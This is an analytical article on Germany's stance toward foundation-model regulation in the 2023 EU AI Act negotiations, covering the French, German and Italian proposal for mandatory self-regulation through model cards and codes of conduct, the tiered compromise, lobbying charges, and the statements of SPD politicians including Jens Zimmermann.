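# Jens Zimmermann and Germany's position on foundation models in the EU AI Act negotiations of 2023

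## Zimmermann's office and the dispute over foundation models

Jens Zimmermann, a German Social Democrat, sat in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, from October 2013 to March 2025 and was his parliamentary group's spokesperson on digital policy. In November 2023 Germany joined France and Italy in trying to keep binding rules for foundation models out of the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are large AI models trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks. Zimmermann's Social Democratic Party (SPD) governed at the time with the Greens and the Free Democrats (FDP) in the "traffic-light coalition", named after the parties' colours.

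Zimmermann first entered parliament through the SPD's list in Hesse, then held the Odenwald constituency from 2021 until he lost it in the February 2025 election. Progressive Governance's conference biography, *Jens Zimmermann*, lists him as a member of the Finance Committee and the Committee on Digital Affairs in 2022. He also handled money laundering for the SPD group as its rapporteur. The Berlin digital conference re:publica already billed him as digital policy spokesperson in 2019, in its *Jens Zimmermann*. He led the SPD side of the digital policy working group in the coalition talks of autumn 2021.

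The post is parliamentary. A spokesperson presents the group's view to the public and to ministers, and in a governing party can do some of this before the cabinet decides. In August 2022, for instance, the cabinet adopted a digital strategy with goals for every ministry up to 2025. Zimmermann welcomed it in a press release, SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Mit der Digitalstrategie steht der Fahrplan* (2022), and said the government had taken account of the group's comments on a first draft.

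An EU law leaves less room for that kind of influence, because the member states' governments negotiate it in the Council, where a Bundestag spokesperson has no seat or vote. The Economy Ministry and the Digital Ministry led on the AI Act for Germany, according to a Reuters report in Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023). The Greens ran the Economy Ministry and the FDP ran the Digital Ministry, while the SPD held the chancellery but neither of these ministries.

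Members of the Bundestag can question the government in writing, and the opposition Left party did so at length in the summer of 2023. In the federal government's reply (Bundesregierung, 2023), the Economy Ministry explained that compromises came up in the Council at short notice and that the government settled its position at short notice each time. It answered many of the questions only by saying that its review was continuing. A parliamentary group that wanted to shape the German line would therefore have needed to reach the ministries early. Zimmermann's title alone is not enough to tell whether he tried to, or what he thought of foundation models.

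### Why general models did not fit the AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as product regulation. The proposal sorted AI systems by the risk their use creates. It would ban a few uses, such as social scoring, the rating of people by their behaviour or personal characteristics. It classed a longer list of uses as high-risk, including some in education, law enforcement and the courts. Providers would have to show that a high-risk system met requirements on matters such as data quality and documentation before selling it. Most other systems would face light obligations or none.

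This scheme works only if somebody can say what a system is for. A foundation model has no single purpose, since the same model can be used in a homework helper and in a tool that screens job applicants. In its reply to the Left, the Bundesregierung said it did not regard foundation models as high-risk systems, because they lack the concrete purpose that would put them on the list. The Left also asked whether a school that uses ChatGPT in class could become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties that follow. The government answered that this would depend on the particular use and on the final wording of the list.

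Lawmakers had two broad ways to deal with this. They could regulate only those who put a model to a risky use, which would keep the Act's logic intact and spare developers duties for uses they never planned. Or they could place duties on the model's developer as well. The argument for the second option is that a small company building a product on somebody else's model cannot inspect the training data or repair a fault in the model, whatever duties the law gives it. Much of the 2023 dispute was about how far the developer's duties should go and whether they should be in the law at all.

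### How a trilogue works

The Council and the European Parliament must agree on a text before it becomes law. Each adopts its own version of the Commission's proposal, and their negotiators then meet the Commission in closed sessions called trilogues to settle the differences. Political rounds alternate with technical meetings where officials work through the wording.

In the trilogue, the country that holds the Council's rotating presidency negotiates for all the member states. In the second half of 2023 this was Spain. Before a round, the presidency asks the states' ambassadors in Brussels how far it may go. In a note of 28 November, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the EU, 2023), the presidency set out compromise texts on foundation models and other open points. It asked the delegations which concessions they could accept, so that it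 would have a revised mandate for the session of 6 December. One of the questions was whether they would exempt open-source models that pose no systemic risk. A government that dislikes a proposal therefore has its chance to object inside the Council, before the presidency goes back to Parliament. If enough large states object, the presidency has little left to offer Parliament.

### The positions before November 2023

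The Commission's original proposal contained no rules for general-purpose AI. According to a chronology the law firm Taylor Wessing published in late November 2023, the Council added them over the following year and a half. Under Slovenia's presidency, the text still exempted general-purpose systems unless someone used them for a purpose the Act covered. France's presidency then introduced duties for systems that might be used for high-risk purposes, and the Czech presidency went further. France had thus helped bring general-purpose AI into the Act before it became one of the main opponents of rules for foundation models.

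The member states adopted their common position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to *Council of EU* (2022), certain high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems that might become part of a high-risk system, but only after the Commission had consulted, assessed the impact and specified in a later legal act how the requirements should work. The member states thus accepted the principle of binding rules but put off nearly all of the content. The vote was unanimous, though Germany attached a statement that it still saw room for improvement.

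Parliament wanted the duties in the law itself. It adopted its position in plenary on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to Mondaq's *European Parliament adopts negotiating mandate on European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act*. The adopted text, in the European Parliament's *Texts adopted* (2023), defines a foundation model as one that is trained "on broad data at scale", designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition excludes simpler models that serve a limited set of applications.

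Under Parliament's Article 28b, the provider of a foundation model would have to do the following before putting it on the market:

- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks that remain;
- examine the training data for suitability and bias;
- test the model for performance, predictability, safety and cybersecurity, among other things, with independent experts involved;
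- limit and measure its use of energy and resources;
- write documentation that lets companies further down the chain meet their own duties;
- run a quality management system and enter the model in an EU database.

Providers of generative models, which produce text, images, audio or video, would also have to disclose that the content is machine-generated, build in safeguards against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. Providers that released their models as open source would not be exempt. Parliament stated that these duties did not make foundation models high-risk systems. It justified them on the grounds that downstream companies lack control over the model, which creates an imbalance of power. It also conceded that methods for outside audits were still immature, which is one reason the article relies on developers' own testing.

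Parliament's long list applied to every foundation model, whatever its size. By August 2023 the German government had not decided whether to support it. In its reply to the Left, the government described the choice between the Council's approach and Parliament's as a central subject of the trilogues, and pointed to the Council's rules for general-purpose systems as the answer to the risks. It wanted requirements for generative AI to be proportionate and not to discourage European developers.

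### The tiered approach

A compromise between the two positions emerged in October. At a trilogue on 2 and 3 October, the Commission suggested orally that some basic practices, such as documentation and testing, should apply to all foundation models, and that further duties, such as outside audits, should be considered for some. This account is third-hand, though the later drafts fit it well. Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023) relies on a newsletter that quotes the news service Contexte. The Commission's idea became known as the tiered approach, with basic duties for every foundation model and stricter ones for the most capable.

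Spain's presidency drew up a tiered approach for the trilogue of 24 October, initially with three tiers. All foundation models would be subject to transparency obligations. "Very capable" models, identified by the amount of computation used to train them, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), would have additional obligations. A third set of rules would cover general-purpose systems with very many users.

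This description comes from a critic of the plan. On the day of the trilogue, the European AI Forum objected in *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023) that the amount of computation doesn't show what a model can do or how dangerous it is, that any fixed number would need constant updating, and that developers could easily get around it. The German developer Aleph Alpha also signed the statement. The Forum goes too far in claiming that computation and capability are unrelated, since developers have mostly obtained more capable models by training with more computation. Its point about updating is stronger, and the presidency's draft of late November partly addressed it by letting the Commission adjust the threshold.

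The statement's signatories did not oppose tiers as such. They proposed a legal duty for every developer to document its models and test them internally for weaknesses. Developers who kept their models closed would also face outside testing before release and independent audits afterwards. The best-known German company in the field signed the statement less than four weeks before the three governments' joint paper became public.

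The trilogue of 24 October brought agreement on tiers closer. According to Taylor Wessing, Parliament gave up its demand for one set of rules for all foundation models. The law firm Morgan Lewis noted in *European trilogue session on EU AI Act concludes with questions remaining* (2023) that the criteria for a "high-impact" model were still open. The negotiators set their next political round for 6 December. On 5 November the presidency followed up with a draft that would have had the Commission define the most powerful models within 18 months of the Act's entry into force, while Parliament wanted the definition in the Act. They still disagreed about how to draw the line between tiers, but no longer about whether to have them.

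### From the breakdown to the final trilogue

The talks broke down a few days later. Taylor Wessing dates the setback to 9 November, when several states, above all Germany, France and Italy, opposed any regulation of foundation models in a Council working group. It also reports that Parliament's representatives ended the meeting two hours early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German member of the European Parliament Axel Voss, placed the walkout on Friday, 10 November. Most likely, the states objected in the Council on the Thursday and Parliament's side left a joint meeting the next day. Zenner told IAPP, in *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, that he would have put the Act's chances at zero to ten per cent when he left the room, but that by the middle of the following week he put them back at 50 per cent.

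Taylor Wessing calls the three countries' move a U-turn under pressure from national AI companies. That seems only partly right for Germany. In its August reply, the government did not commit to duties for the models themselves, so it broke no public promise of that kind. But it had relied on the Council's rules for general-purpose systems, which were meant to be binding. Aleph Alpha publicly demanded different legal duties in October, though its representatives may have gone further in private.

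On 18 November, Reuters' *Exclusive-Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (Rinke, 2023) reported on the joint paper in which the three governments called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Other outlets carried the story over the next two days. On 19 November, the Commission circulated a compromise that kept the tiers, weakened the duties and replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", the term used in the final Act. Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reported that a technical meeting on 27 November still ended without progress on the issue.

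Under the version of the tiered approach in the presidency's note of 28 November, every provider of a general-purpose model would have to evaluate it, document it, respect copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. The upper tier, now called systemic risk, would cover models that had capabilities on a par with the most advanced models or a large reach in the EU market. The draft presumed such capabilities if a model was trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and such a reach if it had at least 10,000 registered business users. Providers in this tier would also have to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. They could show compliance by following a Commission-approved code of practice or by other adequate means.

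The member states' ambassadors were due to discuss foundation models on 1 December. That day, researchers at Stanford CRFM (2023), a university centre that studies these models, still described the Council as divided, with Spain's presidency supporting two tiers and the three governments supporting self-regulation. Time was also short, since Belgium would take over the presidency in January and a European election would follow in June 2024. Dragoș Tudorache, one of Parliament's two negotiators, called 6 December "the last date" and said the negotiators had reserved the whole day and, if necessary, the night.

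By early on Thursday 7 December, the negotiators had provisional terms for general-purpose AI, according to IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*, but the rules on law enforcement then held them up. They reached a deal on the whole Act late on 8 December. The next day, the Council announced the deal as the outcome of a three-day "marathon" in a press release, which ChatGPT Is Eating the World reprinted in *Council of the EU summary of AI Act agreement* (2023).

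## The French, German and Italian proposal for codes of conduct

France, Germany and Italy circulated their joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, on 18 November 2023, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. It is a "non-paper", an informal text in which governments set out a position without formally committing to it. The three governments welcomed the AI Act as a whole and praised the Spanish presidency's efforts to find a compromise with Parliament. But they said they were "opposed to a two-tier approach for foundation models", which was the compromise Spain was working on.

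### The premise that risk lies in the application

The governments held that the Act regulates "the application of AI and not the technology as such", because the inherent risks lie in the application. They therefore wanted to separate models from general-purpose AI systems. The model is the trained network, and the system is the product a company builds around it, as OpenAI built ChatGPT around its GPT models. They thought rules for general-purpose systems fit the Act's risk-based approach, but they opposed statutory rules for the underlying models, calling such rules "un-tested norms".

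The premise that harm comes from how a model is applied holds in many cases. A model that would rank job applicants unfairly hurts nobody until an employer uses it for that. The premise is weaker where a fault in the model passes into every product built on it. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute made this point in Science Media Center Germany's *AI Act* (2023), a press briefing held on 7 December during the final trilogue. She compared regulating only applications to putting a filter in every household when the spring that supplies them contains lead. Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, added dangers that come from what a model can do, such as helping to write malware or prepare a chemical attack, which no developer lists as intended applications.

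The three governments did not apply their premise consistently either. They wanted the codes of conduct to ensure the security of foundation models "against abuse", which is a property of the model.

### What was mandatory about the self-regulation

Developers would have had to write a model card for each foundation model and make it available. The governments called this "the mandatory element" of the scheme. The card would explain how the model works, what it can do and what its limits are. Their examples of what to include were the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the intended use, known limitations, the results of studies on bias, and red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The cards would follow best practice among developers, so the industry would largely have set its own standard. An "AI governance body" could help to develop guidelines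 and check how developers applied the cards.

The joint paper's model card requirement is a duty to disclose. Parliament's Article 28b would also have obliged developers to reduce foreseeable risks. Under the joint paper, a developer that had tested its model poorly would apparently have complied as long as it disclosed this on the card.

It is also unclear where the duty would have come from. The governments pointed to Article 69 of the draft Act, which only encouraged voluntary codes for systems outside the high-risk class. Euronews, carrying a Reuters report, described the commitments as voluntary but binding on small and large providers. In *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, The Decoder interpreted this to mean that the commitments would bind a company once it signed up. Under that interpretation, a developer could have avoided the duty by not signing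 up. However, the joint paper does not mention signing up and requires a card for "each foundation model", which suggests a general duty.

After the deal, Franziska Brantner, a Green state secretary in the Economy Ministry, gave another account. She told the Bundestag's digital committee on 13 December that Germany had never wanted to keep the models out of the regulation altogether, and had wanted codes for the smaller ones (Bundestag, *Wortprotokoll der 54. Sitzung*, 2023). This is hard to reconcile with the joint paper, in which the governments made no distinction by size and rejected two tiers outright.

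### An example: a misleading model card

Suppose a developer writes on its model card that bias tests found no difference between groups of job applicants, and leaves out the tests that did find one. A small company relies on the card and builds a tool for screening applications.

The company is the most likely to notice that the tool marks some applicants down, through its own tests or a customer's complaint. The governance body might also notice if it checks the card. But the governments did not propose giving it a right to inspect the model or the developer's test results, so it could spot a missing entry more easily than a false one. An independent researcher or a rejected applicant might also find the fault, but the governments promised only companies an easy way to report breaches, and a company that depends on the developer's model may hesitate to complain.

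If the company reports the matter, the only immediate consequence is that the authority makes the suspected violation public. Publication could seriously harm a developer whose customers include banks or public agencies, and it could be unfair, because the governments described no hearing for the developer beforehand. If the developer then corrects the card, the case is over.

If the developer refuses, it pays no fine and can go on selling the model. The governments wanted an observation period first, but did not say how long it should last. The EU could set up a system of sanctions only if developers repeatedly breached the transparency requirements and failed to correct breaches that others reported, and only after analysing the failures and assessing the impact of penalties. New penalties would probably have required new legislation, and the AI Act had already taken two and a half years.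 They would have been very unlikely to apply retroactively to the original card. In the meantime, the small company would have had to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems using false information.

### How the paper came about

Reinhard Brandl, a member of the opposition CDU/CSU group, asked in the committee session of 13 December who had written the paper. Brantner first answered "France, Germany and Italy". When Brandl pressed for the ministry responsible, she said that the three economy ministers had met in Rome and decided to draw up a common position. A joint process within the German government followed, and the partners then sent the text to the Spanish presidency.

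Klaus Meyer-Cabri, a department head at the Justice Ministry, added that the whole government had coordinated the paper, rather than a single ministry writing it and agreeing it with France and Italy. The government formally included the SPD's ministers. He described the paper as a basis for the talks on the presidency's mandate, so it gave Germany a way to influence a trilogue in which it had no seat. Neither official named a drafter or said which ministry had pushed hardest.

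The Rome meeting is apparently the October summit that the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) describes, where French, German and Italian officials also met tech industry representatives. Economy Minister Robert Habeck, a Green, called afterwards for "innovation-friendly regulation on AI, including general purpose AI". Nine days after the three states objected in the Council working group, their joint paper gave reasons for the objections and proposed an alternative.

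### Wissing and the G7 code

Digital Minister Volker Wissing of the FDP made the fullest public case for codes. He told the same committee session that he had personally proposed a code of conduct at the G7 digital ministers' conference, partly to prepare the ground for the AI Act. The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, published its voluntary code for developers of advanced AI on 30 October 2023 as part of its Hiroshima process. Under the code, developers should assess and reduce risks, report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, share information about incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. France, Germany and Italy named the G7 principles as a possible model in their joint paper, but they proposed making only the documentation of what models can and cannot do mandatory.

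Wissing argued that a common code creates a level playing field and that countries can control the security risks of AI only by acting globally. He also feared that regulating the technology itself would have effects nobody could foresee. He thought AI might change so fast that Europe's rules would soon no longer fit, and developers would leave. In November he had told Reuters, as quoted by DailyAI, "We need to regulate the applications and not the technology".

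His worry about speed is his strongest argument. Hacker, who opposed self-regulation, also thought that the amount of training computation might become a poor guide to a model's dangers within a year. The argument about the level playing field is less convincing, because a voluntary code favours companies that ignore it, whereas the AI Act applies to every company that sells in the EU, including American and Chinese ones. A developer that moved abroad would therefore still have to comply unless it gave up its European customers. Wissing's global approach would have to include China, which does not belong to the G7.

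### Objections and support before the deal

Most critics focused on enforcement. Hacker said a company can simply leave a code it no longer likes, as Twitter did under Elon Musk. Wachter used the legal term *lex imperfecta*, a law without a penalty for breaking it, and said the only incentive it creates is to ignore the rule. Jascha Bareis of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology asked how a rule could be mandatory without sanctions. In *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, Bareis (2023) also described the proposal as lofty principles with no outside check. This goes too far, because the governments envisaged a body that could check the model cards and an authority that would publish suspected breaches.

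The German officials defended codes mainly for their flexibility. Meyer-Cabri said the government had wanted mandatory self-regulation for models because they were the most dynamic area, and Brantner hoped that codes would be quicker to revise than statutes. Flexibility is a good reason to keep technical detail out of the law, but it does not explain why breaching the duty itself should carry no penalty. The presidency's draft of 28 November already placed duties in the Act and made a code of practice one way to meet them.

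Germany's federal and state data protection authorities also opposed taking foundation models out of the Act in favour of self-regulation. They argued that legal uncertainty would unsettle citizens and companies, as Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported on 30 November. On 28 November, AI experts had written to the German government that an Act without foundation models would be "a historic failure", according to Bareis. Amnesty International called the choice between innovation and regulation a false dichotomy, in ANSA's *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act* (2023). A European Parliament official told Euractiv (2023) that the French, German and Italian paper was "a declaration of war".

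On 26 November, the science and democracy organisation Atomium sent a separate open letter to Chancellor Olaf Scholz and the French and Italian leaders. Its signatories warned that companies regulating themselves might put profit before public safety. *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists* (Davies, 2023) reported the letter and a YouGov poll in which more than two thirds of respondents supported regulating foundation models. The poll is weak evidence against the French, German and Italian proposal, because Control AI, the campaign group behind it, wanted such rules and respondents were not choosing between a statute and a code with model cards.

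Industry associations mostly sided with the governments. Bitkom, which represents Germany's digital industry, backed the joint paper on 23 November. In Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), its president Ralf Wintergerst called the tiered approach a wrong turn because a model's size is no measure of its risk. He also argued that a developer cannot foresee or fully prevent the effects of what others build on its model. Wachter's answer was that if a technology has so many uses that nobody can predict the risks, it is a high-risk technology. Her argument is slightly too broad, since it would also apply to ordinary computers. But most of the disputed duties required a developer to test the model, document it and fix what it could, not to foresee every use.

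The German AI Association (2023), which represents more than 400 smaller AI companies and entrepreneurs, agreed with the governments that regulation should focus on applications, and it disliked the FLOP threshold. But it wanted a clearly defined list of minimum requirements for model developers, so that the companies using their models could meet their own duties.

### The charge of lobbying

Critics attributed the three governments' position to pressure from two start-ups, Aleph Alpha in Germany and Mistral in France. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023) made this charge before the deal, and the group added detail in March 2024. By the group's count, Aleph Alpha met German ministers and state secretaries, including Scholz, Habeck and Wissing, 12 times between June and November 2023. Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, also attended the cabinet's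 retreat at Meseberg in August. Mistral's main lobbyist was Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for digital affairs, who had said while in office in 2022 that "we need more regulation".

The German organisation LobbyControl obtained a set of Aleph Alpha's lobby papers. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the company insisted in them that the law should regulate only applications, not models. It seems to have sought lighter regulation in private than in October, when it signed the European AI Forum's call for legal duties on developers.

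Aleph Alpha's access to the government and agreement with its position do not prove that the company changed the government's mind. The draft Act had focused on regulating uses of AI since 2021, and the government had already taken that approach in its August reply to the Left. Larger organisations were lobbying for the same position. The German and French industry federations, BDI and MEDEF, wrote to the negotiators against two-tier rules, as Table.Media reported the day before the joint paper circulated. Aleph Alpha probably strengthened a view that ministers were already inclined to hold. It had 12 meetings, and no comparable number with critics is on record.

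### Would rules for models have burdened European developers most?

The claim is partly plausible, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed and is therefore a greater burden for a small company than for Google. The German AI Association also feared that European developers would have to reveal trade secrets.

Hacker cited a study that The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, had published the day before the briefing. It covered models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP or more, which cost around €60 million to develop, and put the cost of complying with Parliament's proposal at about one per cent of that, or some €600,000 per model. Hacker concluded that Aleph Alpha and Mistral could afford it, particularly as the rules largely described what good developers already did. The percentage would be higher for a cheaper model, though. If compliance still cost €600,000, it would add ten per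 cent to the cost of a model that took €6 million to develop.

That argument applies to Parliament's original list, which covered models of every size, but it is much weaker against the tiered approach that the three governments rejected. Under the draft of 28 November, the expensive duties applied only to the upper tier, and Hacker thought that even GPT-4 probably fell below its computation threshold. A European developer could still have entered that tier through its number of business users, but only after considerable commercial success. In DOT Europe's *AI Act* (2023), associations of European and international companies also objected to the rules for models, so Europe's start-ups were not alone in fearing them.

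The governments wanted the same code for everyone for a different reason. According to The Decoder, they worried that if a code bound only the large, mostly American providers, customers would trust the smaller European ones less. This worry weakens the claim about burdens, because it assumes that customers value binding rules and that a developer can benefit from being bound by them.

Mistral's head, Arthur Mensch, later called the final Act "perfectly manageable", and Aleph Alpha's Jonas Andrulis said it was fine. But the final Act imposed lighter duties than Parliament had wanted, so their remarks are weak evidence of how Parliament's version would have affected the two companies.

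The claim also leaves out most of the European industry. Hacker put Europe's share of the models published in 2022 at under ten per cent, against 73 per cent for the United States, and pointed out that far more European companies build on models than develop them. Exempting developers would have relieved mainly American firms and shifted compliance work to these European customers. The German AI Association saw a further risk to the developers it wanted to protect, because without good documentation, customers may prefer the largest suppliers, which are best able to cover their legal liability.

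## What Zimmermann and the SPD said

No statement by Zimmermann on foundation models or the joint paper is known from October 2023 to February 2024, when Germany fought over them and then accepted the result. He did not speak on the AI Act in the plenary debate of 13 October or in the digital committee on 8 and 15 November, and he did not sign the SPD group's press releases on the deal. His colleagues Parsa Marvi and Armand Zorn spoke for the group instead. Zimmermann may have commented in an interview or to a specialist newsletter, but this evidence does not show whether he backed, qualified or opposed the government's line.

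### Zimmermann's statements on AI

Zimmermann's one known statement on the AI Act is a joint press release with Marvi, the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *KI-Verordnung* (2022), dated 1 April 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. In it, they asked the government to work for a law that would allow innovation and protect fundamental rights. They welcomed the principle that rules should become stricter as the risk of a "specific type of use" rises, and named social scoring and facial recognition in public spaces as red lines. They also wanted a public register of AI systems, a right to explanation and correction, and an early start on a German supervisory authority.

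The principle about types of use is weak evidence that Zimmermann shared the three governments' later argument that risk lies in the application, although the two sound similar. He and Marvi were commenting on the Commission's proposal, which contained no rules for general-purpose AI. Parliament later kept the principle while adding duties for model developers, so someone who held it in 2022 could have taken either side in 2023.

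Zimmermann commented on AI again on 11 June 2024, when the OECD presented a report on AI in Germany that three federal ministries had commissioned. In SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *OECD-Bericht zu KI* (2024), he called Germany one of the world's leading countries in AI research and credited the government's strategy. He pointed to about €20 billion in support for semiconductor production and accepted the OECD's criticism that the public administration needed to do more. He mentioned neither the AI Act nor foundation models, so his praise for the government's AI policy does not show that he approved of the joint paper.

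The SPD's division of work may explain Zimmermann's absence from the debates of 2023. Parliamentary groups usually leave a bill to their rapporteurs, and the SPD had assigned the AI Act to Marvi by April 2022 and also to Zorn by September 2022. Zimmermann was a full member of the digital committee, but its minutes list the members without recording attendance. In the plenary debate on 13 October 2023, the SPD's speakers were Marvi, Zorn and Holger Becker.

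### The rapporteurs' line up to June 2023

Marvi and Zorn at first concentrated on high-risk uses. In the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *KI-Regulierung als Chance für Vertrauen und Wettbewerb*, published on 26 September 2022, Marvi supported the government's objection to a Czech draft that would have loosened the classification of high-risk systems. He also called for independent conformity assessment, in which someone other than the provider checks whether a high-risk system meets the requirements.

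In January 2023 the group set out twelve points for the negotiations. In the accompanying press release of 18 January, SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *KI-Verordnung* (2023), Marvi wanted to keep a broad definition of AI and to ban social scoring, emotion recognition and biometric recognition in public spaces. Zorn asked for transparency and labelling duties, independent checks and a longer list of high-risk uses, and said the Council's position fell short on these points.

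Neither of them mentioned foundation models in the release, although ChatGPT had been out for seven weeks and the Council had just adopted its own provisions on general-purpose AI. A longer list of high-risk uses would not have covered these models, since they have no single purpose.

Marvi addressed the gap on 14 June 2023, the day Parliament adopted its position. In a press release from the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion, he said that Parliament had found well-fitting rules for generative AI. He said the EU would be the first to create binding rules for the development and use of such applications that went beyond voluntary commitments and codes, and called this "a great success". Zorn added that the negotiators should now keep what Parliament had achieved and not water it down, but his example was the bans on certain AI systems.

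Marvi's statement is the clearest evidence that the SPD group's line differed from the government's November position. He praised Parliament for going further than codes, and five months later Germany proposed codes in place of statutory duties. He spoke of generative AI, not foundation models in general, but he included its development as well as its use, so his praise covered duties on those who build the models. He did not say which of the duties in Article 28b he considered essential, or whether they should apply to small developers.

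### The debates of October and November

Marvi defended some of those duties on 13 October, when the Bundestag debated motions by the CDU/CSU and the far-right AfD. According to the Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht, 129. Sitzung* (2023), he listed disinformation, discrimination and the spread of sensitive personal data among the risks of generative AI, and said that many researchers and developers agreed that binding rules were needed. He supported Parliament's demand that companies disclose the copyrighted material they use in training, but considered this only a first step towards protecting artists and writers.

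Marvi also wanted to keep Parliament's provisions on energy and resources. He said training GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, had taken as much electricity as 200 people use in a year and as much water as more than 5,000 people drink in a day. Both demands concern how a company builds a model, so he was not arguing for rules on applications alone.

Marvi was less forthcoming on 8 November, the day before Germany, France and Italy objected to rules for foundation models in the Council working group. The digital committee was debating a motion in which the Left asked the government to treat foundation models and general-purpose systems like high-risk systems. According to the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 48. Sitzung* (2023), he agreed with the Left on transparency and labelling and repeated his support for the disclosure of copyrighted training data, but rejected the motion as not fully thought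 through. He did not comment on the motion's demand about foundation models.

The other large groups did. Ronja Kemmer of the CDU/CSU said that one had to judge the specific application. Tabea Rößner of the Greens thought that a blanket high-risk label went too far and wanted a balanced, more flexible solution. Maximilian Funke-Kaiser of the FDP warned that Europe would no longer be able to develop such models. He then thanked the government for addressing foundation models in its own position and for seeing that the EU should not overregulate them. So at least one governing party knew the direction of German policy before the talks broke down, and welcomed it. Marvi's failure to respond means little, because he had spoken earlier in the session and each group had only one three-minute turn.

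A week later, the government explained its position to the committee. This was three days before the joint paper, and Parliament's negotiators had already walked out of the talks. Reinhard Brandl of the CDU/CSU asked how the government wanted to regulate foundation models. Anna Christmann, a Green member of parliament and the Economy Ministry's commissioner for the digital economy and start-ups, answered that it wanted to treat the development of models separately from their application. It sought rules on transparency and some general information for development, and wanted applications to be regulated in the core of the Act. The Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung* (2023) records her saying that the government and Parliament agreed that transparency rules should exist.

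Christmann did not mention codes of conduct for models or an initial phase without sanctions. A member who relied on her answer could have expected a short list of legal transparency duties, which is much more than the joint paper offered.

That may be one reason why the SPD did not press her. Marvi spoke next and asked about the AI Safety Summit that Britain had hosted at the start of the month, particularly about cooperation with China, the influence of civil society and the complaint that the summit had neglected present-day risks. Zorn spent most of his time asking how the law would distinguish real-time from retrospective biometric identification. Both topics were on the agenda, and biometric surveillance had been an SPD priority since 2022. But neither of the SPD's two rapporteurs asked about the issue that had just stopped the negotiations.

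Joana Cotar, a member without a parliamentary group, asked the hardest question. She cited Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist whom Britain had chosen to chair the summit's expert panel. Bengio had said he was concerned that Germany, France and others were torpedoing the talks to support national champions such as Aleph Alpha. Christmann replied that Germany wanted to finish the negotiations quickly and to secure the best conditions for those developing AI models in Europe, though the second aim does little to rebut the charge.

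### The CDU/CSU motion that the coalition rejected

In the same session the committee voted on the CDU/CSU's motion of July 2023, *Europäische KI-Verordnung*. Much of the motion asked for lighter rules, including a narrower definition of AI, fewer documentation requirements and no separate fundamental rights assessment. The CDU/CSU justified this by pointing to the dominance of American and Chinese foundation models.

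On foundation models, however, the CDU/CSU did not ask for self-regulation. It wanted the documentation duties of Article 28b to apply only to very large developers, which the EU would list according to clear criteria. Models below the threshold would only have to follow the Act's rules for systems that are not high-risk. The group took this idea from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which places the heaviest duties on the largest ones. Like Parliament, it argued that companies that buy a model need the documentation.

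The CDU/CSU had therefore proposed a simple tiered approach three months before the Commission suggested one in the trilogue. Its motion was stricter than the joint paper towards the largest developers, because it would have written their documentation duties into the law from the start. It was more lenient towards small developers, who would have needed a model card under the joint paper. The CDU/CSU also wanted to delete the copyright duties for foundation models and leave the matter to the EU's copyright directive, which Marvi had criticised in October.

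The SPD, the Greens, the FDP and the Left voted against the motion, the CDU/CSU voted for it and the AfD abstained. Zorn said that the motion did not go far enough and that the SPD was trying to influence the trilogue through the government. Rößner said the motion was inconsistent because it demanded uniform enforcement but opposed a large EU authority. Maximilian Mordhorst of the FDP praised much of it but said civil rights were missing. None of the three governing parties cited the clause on foundation models as a reason, according to the committee's report, the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales* (2023), so their votes do not show that they rejected tiers.

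Among the governing parties, the FDP was the most united. Funke-Kaiser called the G7 code the really important step, and his party's digital minister took much the same view. The Greens' position is less clear. Rößner said on 8 November that her group agreed with the Greens in the European Parliament, who had proposed a risk-based approach similar to the Digital Services Act. That approach is closer to tiers than to a single code for everyone, yet a ministry run by her own party helped to produce the joint paper. The SPD's rapporteurs had argued most clearly for binding rules but had not committed to a particular design.

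### How much influence the SPD group had

Zorn's plan to work through the government depended on which ministries were in charge. Benjamin Brake, a department head at the Digital Ministry, told the committee on 15 November that the Economy Ministry and the Justice Ministry led on the AI Act, while his own ministry handled the G7 process. The FDP ran both the Justice Ministry and the Digital Ministry. Reuters had named the Digital Ministry as a lead on the Act instead of the Justice Ministry, and the CDU/CSU wrote in its motion that the Digital Ministry was supposed to conduct the actual negotiations in Brussels. Brake's account of the formal roles is probably the most reliable, since he had no obvious reason to understate his ministry's part. The difference hardly mattered for the SPD, which ran none of the three ministries.

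The CDU/CSU saw this arrangement as a symptom of a quarrel among the three governing parties that weakened Germany in Brussels. Brake said that the government spoke with one voice. The G7 role gave Wissing a separate forum for promoting codes of conduct, while the SPD had no similar forum for its own ideas about generative AI.

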